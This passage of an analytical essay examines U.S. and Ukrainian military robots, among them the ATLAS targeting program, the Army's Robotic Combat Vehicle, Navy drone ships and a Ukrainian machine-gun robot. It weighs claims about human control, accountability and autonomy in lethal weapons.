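Michael Horowitz, then a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, did not have this explanation when he spoke to Tucker. He said it was "not entirely clear the ATLAS program would be fully autonomous", because even the directive left doubt about what counts as an autonomous weapon. He thought the planned change of wording was a good step, but wanted any revision to spell out the human's role and ensure that the system was safe and reliable. The added paragraph did not describe the human's role, though the engineers described it in interviews.

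Their account leaves unclear what would happen under fire. Russell warned of automation bias, in which people come to press whatever button the machine recommends. Scharre thought small design choices could encourage it. He said bright red crosshairs around an object encourage soldiers to shoot, whereas a yellow marker, along with training that holds them accountable for wrongful deaths, would make them more careful. Reago's answer was to involve the soldier at several points instead of only at the end. That is sensible, but the speed goal makes it harder. If a crew now needs a minute per target, ATLAS has to cut that to 20 seconds, including the gunner's careful look through the sights.

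Russell also argued that the Army could easily remove the approval step later. Reago replied that in 30 years of work on target recognition, no senior Army leader had ever told him they wanted to take the human out. Two months later, Bruce Jette, the Army's acquisition chief, described a tank turret that would hunt for targets and kill them without asking permission. "It just shoots," he said. *Top US Army official* (Field, 2019), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that Jette repeated the idea in October, arguing that it was easier to build the whole chain first and add stopping points afterward than to join separately built pieces.

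Field thinks Jette was probably talking about ATLAS. Jette intended to add an interface for "safety concerns", so his remarks are not evidence that the Army planned to field a turret that fires by itself. But they do support Russell's narrower point that, in a weapon built this way, human approval is added to a machine that already works without it.

### Speculation, doorways and the veto

Tucker thought that objections to military AI sometimes rested more on speculation than on fact, and that the technology community was at times unfair to the military. His other example was a letter in which Microsoft employees protested the company's work on an Army headset. To counter them, he quoted Ryan McCarthy, the Army's undersecretary, who described the headset as a training aid but added that a soldier "could wear this same piece of equipment into combat". McCarthy's statement supports the employees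 at least as much as it supports Tucker. Tucker also acknowledged that he did not know whether the headset or ATLAS would use software that draws red boxes around targets. Outsiders had to speculate because the Army had explained so little. Tucker's criticism is fair to anyone who took the Quartz headline literally, but less fair to Russell, whose main concern was what the Army might do later.

Tucker's other opinion, that the directive is "a poor guide" for ground combat, holds up better. He was thinking of soldiers bursting through a door without knowing who is behind it. The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, so a sight or headset that leaves the choice to the soldier can escape senior review, however strongly it influences that choice. Tucker also thought the software could also protect the people behind the door if it helped soldiers tell real threats from false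 ones. He had no trial results to support this or his closing prediction that American commanders would give up more speed and firepower than their adversaries.

In the same article, he wrongly summarized the directive as requiring humans to have "veto power over the actions of armed robots", with limited exceptions. It requires only "appropriate levels" of human judgment, and senior officials can approve a weapon that nobody can override once it is switched on. Scharre told Breaking Defense that the idea that the directive requires a human in the loop was "a common misconception", and a Pentagon spokesperson advised the publication not to attribute such a requirement to the department.

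Others made the same mistake as Tucker. McCarthy said that week that "our policy is having a human in the loop", which may have been true of the Army's practice but was not in the directive. Russell made a similar mistake when he referred to a "current ban". The absence of a ban makes his warning more serious, since the Pentagon would not have to repeal anything before fielding such a weapon.

### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

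ATLAS was for crewed vehicles. The Army was also planning armed vehicles with nobody aboard, and the main accounts of that program come from the Army, Congress's researchers and reporters other than Tucker. The Congressional Research Service report *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) describes a January 2019 plan for three versions of the vehicle.

| Version | Weight | Transport | Weapons | Survivability |
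|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Up to 10 tons | One per helicopter | Self-defense systems, anti-tank missiles or recoilless weapons | Expendable |
| Medium | 10 to 20 tons | One per C-130 aircraft | Able to defeat light to medium armor | Better than the light version |
| Heavy | 20 to 30 tons | Two per C-17 aircraft | Able to defeat all known enemy armored vehicles | Equal to a crewed vehicle |

Operators in crewed vehicles would control the robots, which would scout ahead and guard the vehicles' flanks. The Army hoped that one operator could eventually run several robots. General John Murray, who led the Army's modernization command, imagined the robots as "either completely autonomous or semi-autonomous as wingmen", according to Kimmons (2019), in *Robotic combat vehicles could change way Army looks, fights*.

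The first trial with soldiers was more modest. In the summer of 2020, at Fort Carson, Colorado, soldiers used two modified Bradley fighting vehicles to control four converted personnel carriers, according to Roque's *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment*. "We're not there 100% yet," said Brigadier General Richard Coffman, who oversaw the effort, in the U.S. Army's *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises*.

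That same year the RAND Corporation ran a tabletop wargame set in the Baltic states in the 2030s. In the first round, American players had remote-controlled robots that worked only within line of sight and when the enemy was not jamming them. Each control vehicle could run just two robots. In the second round the robots could find, identify and engage targets by themselves, and they "never failed to do what the players wanted". The journalist David Axe concluded that remote-controlled vehicles were in some ways worse than both crewed and autonomous ones, and that the Army should not settle for the compromise.

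Wallace and Mills disagreed in *Soggy Boots on Everest and Robotic Warfare* in March 2021. Both worked for Army organizations that were developing the vehicles. They considered the wargame's result nearly a foregone conclusion, and they were right, because RAND had given one side robots that always worked. They wanted the Army to field remote-controlled vehicles first, mostly so that it could learn from them. The Army began using night vision devices in Vietnam and needed many years to become good at fighting in the dark. Early robots would likewise let soldiers develop tactics and trust, and would collect the data engineers needed to improve the software. Nobody agreed on what "full autonomy" meant, so an army waiting for it might wait forever while soldiers kept doing the most dangerous jobs themselves.

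This is a good argument for starting early, but Wallace and Mills did not explain how a remote-controlled robot would keep working when an enemy jammed its link, one of the limits in RAND's first round. They also cited Russia's Uran-9 as a reason to hurry, but its poor performance in Syria could equally be a reason for caution.

In June 2021 the Army test-fired a medium prototype of its Robotic Combat Vehicle at Fort Dix, New Jersey. A person probably fired the weapon remotely, given how the Army planned to control the vehicles. In May 2022, before a second trial with soldiers at Fort Hood, Texas, the Army's new acquisition chief, Doug Bush, said that the medium version had "effectively, been deferred", according to Roque's *US Army ‘defers' Robotic Combat Vehicle-Medium fleet development*. The Army would concentrate on the light version and on software. By March 2024 it had replaced the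 three-vehicle family with a single common chassis.

The software remained a problem. After an off-road test in June 2024, one official said that industry was "nowhere near where people think". Company representatives complained that the Army was too attached to its own autonomy package, and Army officials agreed that the package was not ready. In the U.S. Army's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units*, a colonel said that some robots still needed two soldiers each. At that ratio, a robot can keep soldiers farther from enemy fire, but it doesn't reduce the number of soldiers the Army needs.

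In March 2025 the industry heard that Textron had won the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle competition with its Ripsaw 3. At about the same time, Army leaders put the program on a list of possible cuts. Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition* reported that Major General Glenn Dean told staff by email on May 1 that the Army would "stop development". An Army source said the service still needed robotic combat vehicles but wanted a group of vendors to supply the machines and software, rather than depend on one company and "pay almost $3 million per copy". Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, called the decision "a real mistake", according to Defense Daily's *Collins Slams Army’s Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle*.

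Nobody was arguing that remote control had failed, so these reasons do not refute Wallace and Mills. But the price was a problem for their plan, since an army that wants to learn by using robots, and losing some, has to be able to afford replacements. By August the Army had a successor effort capped at $650,000 per vehicle, according to IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*. That is less than a quarter of the price the Army had refused to pay. Ukraine was by then already sending armed ground robots into combat.

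## Robots in Ukraine and the US fleet, 2026

Ukraine had used robots in combat at sea even earlier. In *Why the US can’t copy Ukraine’s robot navy* (April 2026), Tucker wrote that Ukraine destroyed eight or more Russian warships in 2023 and 2024 using "just a fraction as many sea drones". Taken literally, that means fewer than eight drones, which is too low because Ukraine often sent several at one ship. The overall result is clear, however. In the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026), David Kirichenko writes that sea drones sank or damaged more than a dozen warships, and that Russia pulled the rest of its Black Sea Fleet out of occupied Crimea.

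Rear Admiral Doug Sasse, the US Navy's assessment chief, told the Navy League's Sea-Air-Space conference that this campaign was "case alpha" in finding new ways to use robots, but he argued that the same approach would fail in the Pacific.

### Distance, exposure and cost

Sasse argues first that the Black Sea's small size and thickly forested shores let a military launch a boat quickly and send it a short way to its target. A boat crossing the Pacific has "no trees to hide behind" and may be watched the whole way.

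A small boat full of explosives relies mainly on surprise for protection, and it loses that protection in the open ocean. A crewed destroyer has nothing to hide behind there either, but it can shoot at whatever an enemy sends.

The Navy wants robots that travel with its crewed ships. Such a vessel must keep up with a carrier strike group (an aircraft carrier and its escorts), which Tucker notes can exceed 35 miles per hour. It must also have long range, run for 30 days, and be cheap. "All those things are violently opposed," Sasse said. More speed requires bigger engines, which burn more fuel. Carrying a month's fuel requires a bigger hull, which needs still more power, so the vessel "starts to look like a frigate" or a destroyer.

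Seahawk, the refined version of Sea Hunter, displaces 145 long tons fully loaded and carries 14,000 gallons of fuel, according to Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026). If the fuel is ordinary diesel, it weighs about 44 long tons, or 30 percent of the ship's loaded weight.

Sasse is right about a robot that has to do everything a warship does. The Navy estimated that a robot ship with missile tubes would cost about $330 million. But the Navy can relax some of the requirements. A ship that refuels on the way doesn't have to carry a month's fuel, and in September the Navy released pictures of a destroyer practicing refueling with Seahawk, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026). In Tucker's reporting, Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, the director of the Navy's surface warfare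 division, said the Navy can also save money by building medium robot ships without the room for 30 years of new equipment that destroyers have, and buying more advanced ones later.

### Seahawk and the order for 30 ships

Sasse said Seahawk would deploy with the Theodore Roosevelt strike group later in 2026, and it did. Captain Garrett Miller, another officer at the conference, expected "thousands" of small USVs in the Pacific by 2030.

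Tucker also wrote that the Navy had taken possession of its "first Sea Hawk" the week before. This is wrong or at least misleading, because according to Naval Today, Leidos delivered the ship in April 2021 under a contract worth about $35.5 million. Tucker may have mistaken a transfer within the Navy for a delivery.

Naval Today reported that the strike group left San Diego for the Middle East in late September, but The Maritime Executive gave the date as October 8. Leidos had announced on September 8 that Seahawk was already operating with the group, probably in training. On October 14 the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, said that no strike group had ever deployed with a USV of this size. In 2016, Robert Work had hoped to see flotillas of uncrewed ships within five years.

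It is uncertain whether Seahawk is armed. Leidos delivered the ship without weapons, and it was meant mainly to carry surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. The Navy has not released the ship's current configuration. Cao told his audience to "imagine having more guns out there", but he could have meant what robot ships might add in the future.

A Leidos statement published by Seapower Magazine, *Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group* (2026), lists what Seahawk can do by itself. It avoids collisions, goes around restricted areas, follows waypoints without GPS and switches to another communications link if the first one fails. The only weapon mentioned in the statement is a missile that Ranger, a different ship, test-fired years earlier. The public evidence therefore points to supervisory control of the steering, with no sign that the software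 can fire anything. If the Navy has put a weapon aboard, it has not told the public who would fire it.

On September 29, the Navy announced an order for 30 medium USVs. Barrett (2026) reports in *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing* that the Navy had picked seven companies to compete at the end of May. After tests at sea, Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic won orders for ten ships each. Trevithick (2026), in *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships*, calls this an important step in an area where the Navy has "persistently struggled". Saronic's design, the Marauder, is 180 feet long, the same length as DARPA's Defiant.

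According to Ceder (2026), in *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*, the price is around $40 million per ship, which comes to about $1.2 billion for all 30. The price per ship is twice what DARPA hoped to pay for each Sea Hunter, before adjusting for inflation, but an eighth of the estimate for the missile ship. It may not include everything the Navy will want to put on board. Sasse was too pessimistic if the new ships can keep up with a carrier for a month at that price. Otherwise, the Navy has avoided his dilemma by lowering its requirements. It is still unclear what weapons the ships might carry and who would fire them.

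### Accountability and the individual shot

Trinque argued that some missions need crews. He said the United States had sent robot boats to the Middle East during its war with Iran, but used them to watch the sea rather than to attack. It had plenty of other ways to sink ships. It was also enforcing a naval blockade, and the destroyer Spruance had stopped a blockade runner the weekend before. "You need manned platforms for that," Trinque said.

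He is right about the last part of the job, because enforcing a blockade usually means ordering a merchant ship to stop, sending people aboard to inspect it and sometimes taking control of it. An exploding boat can't do any of that. But a USV could find the ship and follow it until a crewed vessel arrived, much as DARPA meant Sea Hunter to do with submarines. Other dangerous jobs, such as clearing mines, don't need a crew on site. Cao said in October that the Navy had used underwater robots to do this in the Strait of Hormuz.

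Trinque also promised that "command and control will remain as it is", because commanding officers will still have "the accountability for the proper utilization of all of our systems". Tucker presented this as evidence that human decision-making would remain central, which goes further than what Trinque said.

Being accountable for an action means answering for it afterward. A captain who is asleep when the ship runs aground is still accountable for the grounding. A commander could send out a robot ship with orders to fire at anything that fits a description and be accountable for every shot without approving any of them. Crewed warships already carry defensive guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, and their captains answer for those too. Trinque's promise would hold whether the human was in the loop for firing, on the loop or out of it.

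An officer who will have to answer for a bad shot has a reason to keep control of the weapon. This accountability helps less if the officer does not understand how the software picks targets, or if the ship has lost contact.

### The robot at the intersection

The division of labor is much clearer for the Droid TW 12.7, a tracked UGV with a heavy machine gun. Tucker described it in May in *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), which also appeared in Washington Technology, a sister publication. According to a spokesperson for Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, one of these robots defended a key intersection "under constant adversary attack" for 45 days, and no Ukrainian died. The spokesperson called it the country's "first fully robotic defensive operation of a position".

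The robot relied on aerial drones for continuous, real-time surveillance of the area. Once someone had confirmed a threat, the operator, some 10 kilometers away, received a signal and fired the gun. The spokesperson did not specify who confirmed threats. It may have been someone at the local command and observation post, which also directed the robot's movements, according to Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought*.

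A human therefore fired the gun by remote control. "Fully robotic" meant that no soldiers stood at the intersection. The steering is harder to classify because the manufacturer, DevDroid, advertises software that can set the robot's course, and Business Insider considered it unclear how much the robot could do by itself.

All the detailed accounts come from the unit, the corps above it or the manufacturer, and they give different dates. Tucker places the mission "last summer", meaning 2025, and Business Insider places it in December. December cannot be right, because Khomenko, a writer for the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, cites reports of the mission from November 15. Business Insider may have taken the date from a video that the corps released in December. Summer is doubtful too, because NC13, the company that ran the robot, was not formed until September 2025. The mission probably took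 place that autumn, unless the same soldiers carried it out before the company was formed.

Accounts also differ on how long the robot stayed at its post. Tucker's article suggests that it held one intersection for six weeks without a break. The company's commander, Mykola "Makar" Zinkevych, told DevDroid that the robot drove out each day and withdrew to a covered location each evening, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*. He told Business Insider that it served at several positions and left every two days for servicing. A crew about 4 kilometers behind the front checked the gun, restocked the ammunition and recharged the battery. This took four hours at first, and two after the unit bought spare batteries with its own money.

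Servicing alone would have kept the robot away from its post 4 to 8 percent of the time, and nightly withdrawals much longer, perhaps half the time. Both accounts could be true if the robot hid near its post at night and returned to the crew every second day. Neither account explains what kept Russian soldiers out of the intersection after dark, though the aerial drones presumably helped.

The robot's limited ammunition is another reason to doubt the words "constant adversary attack". It holds 300 rounds, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*. A Browning of this type fires about 500 rounds a minute, so a full load lasts less than 40 seconds of continuous fire. If the crew restocked it every two days, the robot had an average of 150 rounds a day. That is enough to make soldiers hesitate to cross a road, but hardly enough to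 stop repeated large assaults. Zinkevych said the robot was meant to suppress the enemy and discourage advances, which fits these numbers better.

### The same robot in an incident database

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of harm involving artificial intelligence. Its entry on the mission, *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front*, contains the sentence "The AI system directly engaged enemy forces". The OECD labels the text AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as the organization's official view.

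The entry classifies the robot as an AI system because of its "autonomous terrain navigation and remote piloting capabilities", and infers that AI was directly involved in the harm. But those capabilities concern driving, and even if software did some of it, a soldier fired the gun. Remote piloting is also a reason to doubt that the AI engaged anyone. *Our terminator*, an article from the Ukrainian military's news service, ArmyInform, had explained that operators controlled the robot from a secure shelter. Counting such entries would overstate how often AI systems shoot at people.

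### Why Ukraine keeps a soldier on the trigger

Tucker writes that Ukraine "limits what its lethal robots can do". He doesn't cite a law or an order, so he may be describing current practice and opinion more than a binding rule. Olena Kryzhanivska, a defense analyst, told him that Ukrainian forces still operate in places where civilians live, including children and old people. She said that letting ground robots decide to strike and kill would be "a very dangerous development" and that Ukrainians are against it. A Ukrainian official gave a different reason, saying that the missions carry "a high level of responsibility" and that a soldier must control everything that happens in war.

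Kryzhanivska's reason is strong when the robot is in a village, but it would matter less in a strip of ground that every civilian has left. The official's reason would apply there too. It also goes further than Trinque's, because it requires a soldier to be in control during the action as well as someone to answer for it later.

Other Ukrainian weapons already leave more to software. Defense One's *Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning* (2026) describes the TFL-1, a module that lets an exploding aerial drone continue on its own after a human has selected its target, which makes jamming less likely to stop it. The manufacturer says the module makes a hit four times more likely. The Pentagon would classify such a drone as semi-autonomous because a person chooses what it attacks.

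Davyd Aloian, a senior Ukrainian security official, told Defense One he expects that one day "only like 10 guys" will approve interceptions of Russian drones, after which the interceptor will go straight to its target. That would keep a human in the loop, and mistakes should be less deadly because the targets are machines. But ten people facing a mass attack would have very little time for each approval.

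### Batteries, training and prediction

The spokesperson's first complaint about the ground robots was about electricity. "There is never enough of it," the spokesperson told Tucker, and said the same of ammunition. Units install larger batteries or give each robot two to four batteries.

People are also in short supply. A ground operator has to deal with far more obstacles than a drone pilot, and one official called it a "misconception" that any pilot could simply switch to ground robots. Zinkevych told DevDroid that operators from civilian fields often need up to six weeks of training. He refuses to risk "a life for a piece of metal" by sending anyone to retrieve a damaged robot, and uses other robots instead where possible.

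Better software might let one soldier run several robots. Lieutenant Colonel Eric Sturzinger of the US Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center is working on what he calls a Tactical Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. Such systems learn to predict a simplified representation of what comes next, without reproducing every detail. Sturzinger wants drones to predict how an enemy might plan an attack. Tucker suggests that ground robots could then move into position beforehand, but he gives no test results.

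A person could still decide whether such a robot fires, but the prediction might affect that decision. If the robot has driven to a corner because the software predicted an attack there, its operator will be more likely to see the next person who comes around the corner as an attacker.

### "The first great robot war"

Tucker's short documentary *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (July 2026) has a bold title but a more restrained summary. According to the summary, Ukraine is retaking territory with robots while risking fewer people, and Vladimir Putin has "dwindling military options". The war was not over, and a RAND commentary that month, *Ukraine's Winning Strategy Against Russia* (2026), claims that Ukraine "is winning" through attrition. The documentary's title is easier to defend if it means that Ukraine learned to use robots better than Russia did.

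RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (April 2026) describes the capture as a milestone but predicts that ground robots will support infantry, not replace it, for the foreseeable future. Soldiers can climb, jump and wade where wheels and tracks get stuck. Most of the robots are operated remotely, and the enemy can jam a radio link. A fiber-optic cable can't be jammed, but it limits the robot's range and a blast can cut it. Kirichenko adds that when small groups of Russians slip into a town, Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear and hold it.

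Ground robots are better suited to supply work. Kryzhanivska writes that they perform 80 percent of logistics tasks at the front, and the defense ministry wants to reach 100 percent. The robots still need operators, so they do more to save soldiers' lives than to reduce the number of soldiers needed.

In the autumn, Tucker covered how Western armies are responding. In his October article *The real job of the Army’s new ‘robotics technicians’ is constant adaptation*, the Special Forces' training chief argues that the US Army needs more than drone pilots and mechanics. On November 12, Tucker released the first episode of *Defense One Futures: Robot Wars*, part of a video project on how the United States and NATO are bringing robots to the front line.

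His colleague Croxton (2026), in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*, points out that many American UGVs are more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys. A Droid TW 12.7 costs $26,000 to $29,000, according to Euromaidan Press. That is about a hundredth of the Robotic Combat Vehicle's price when the US Army gave up on it. The low price makes Zinkevych's rule about abandoning damaged robots much easier to follow.
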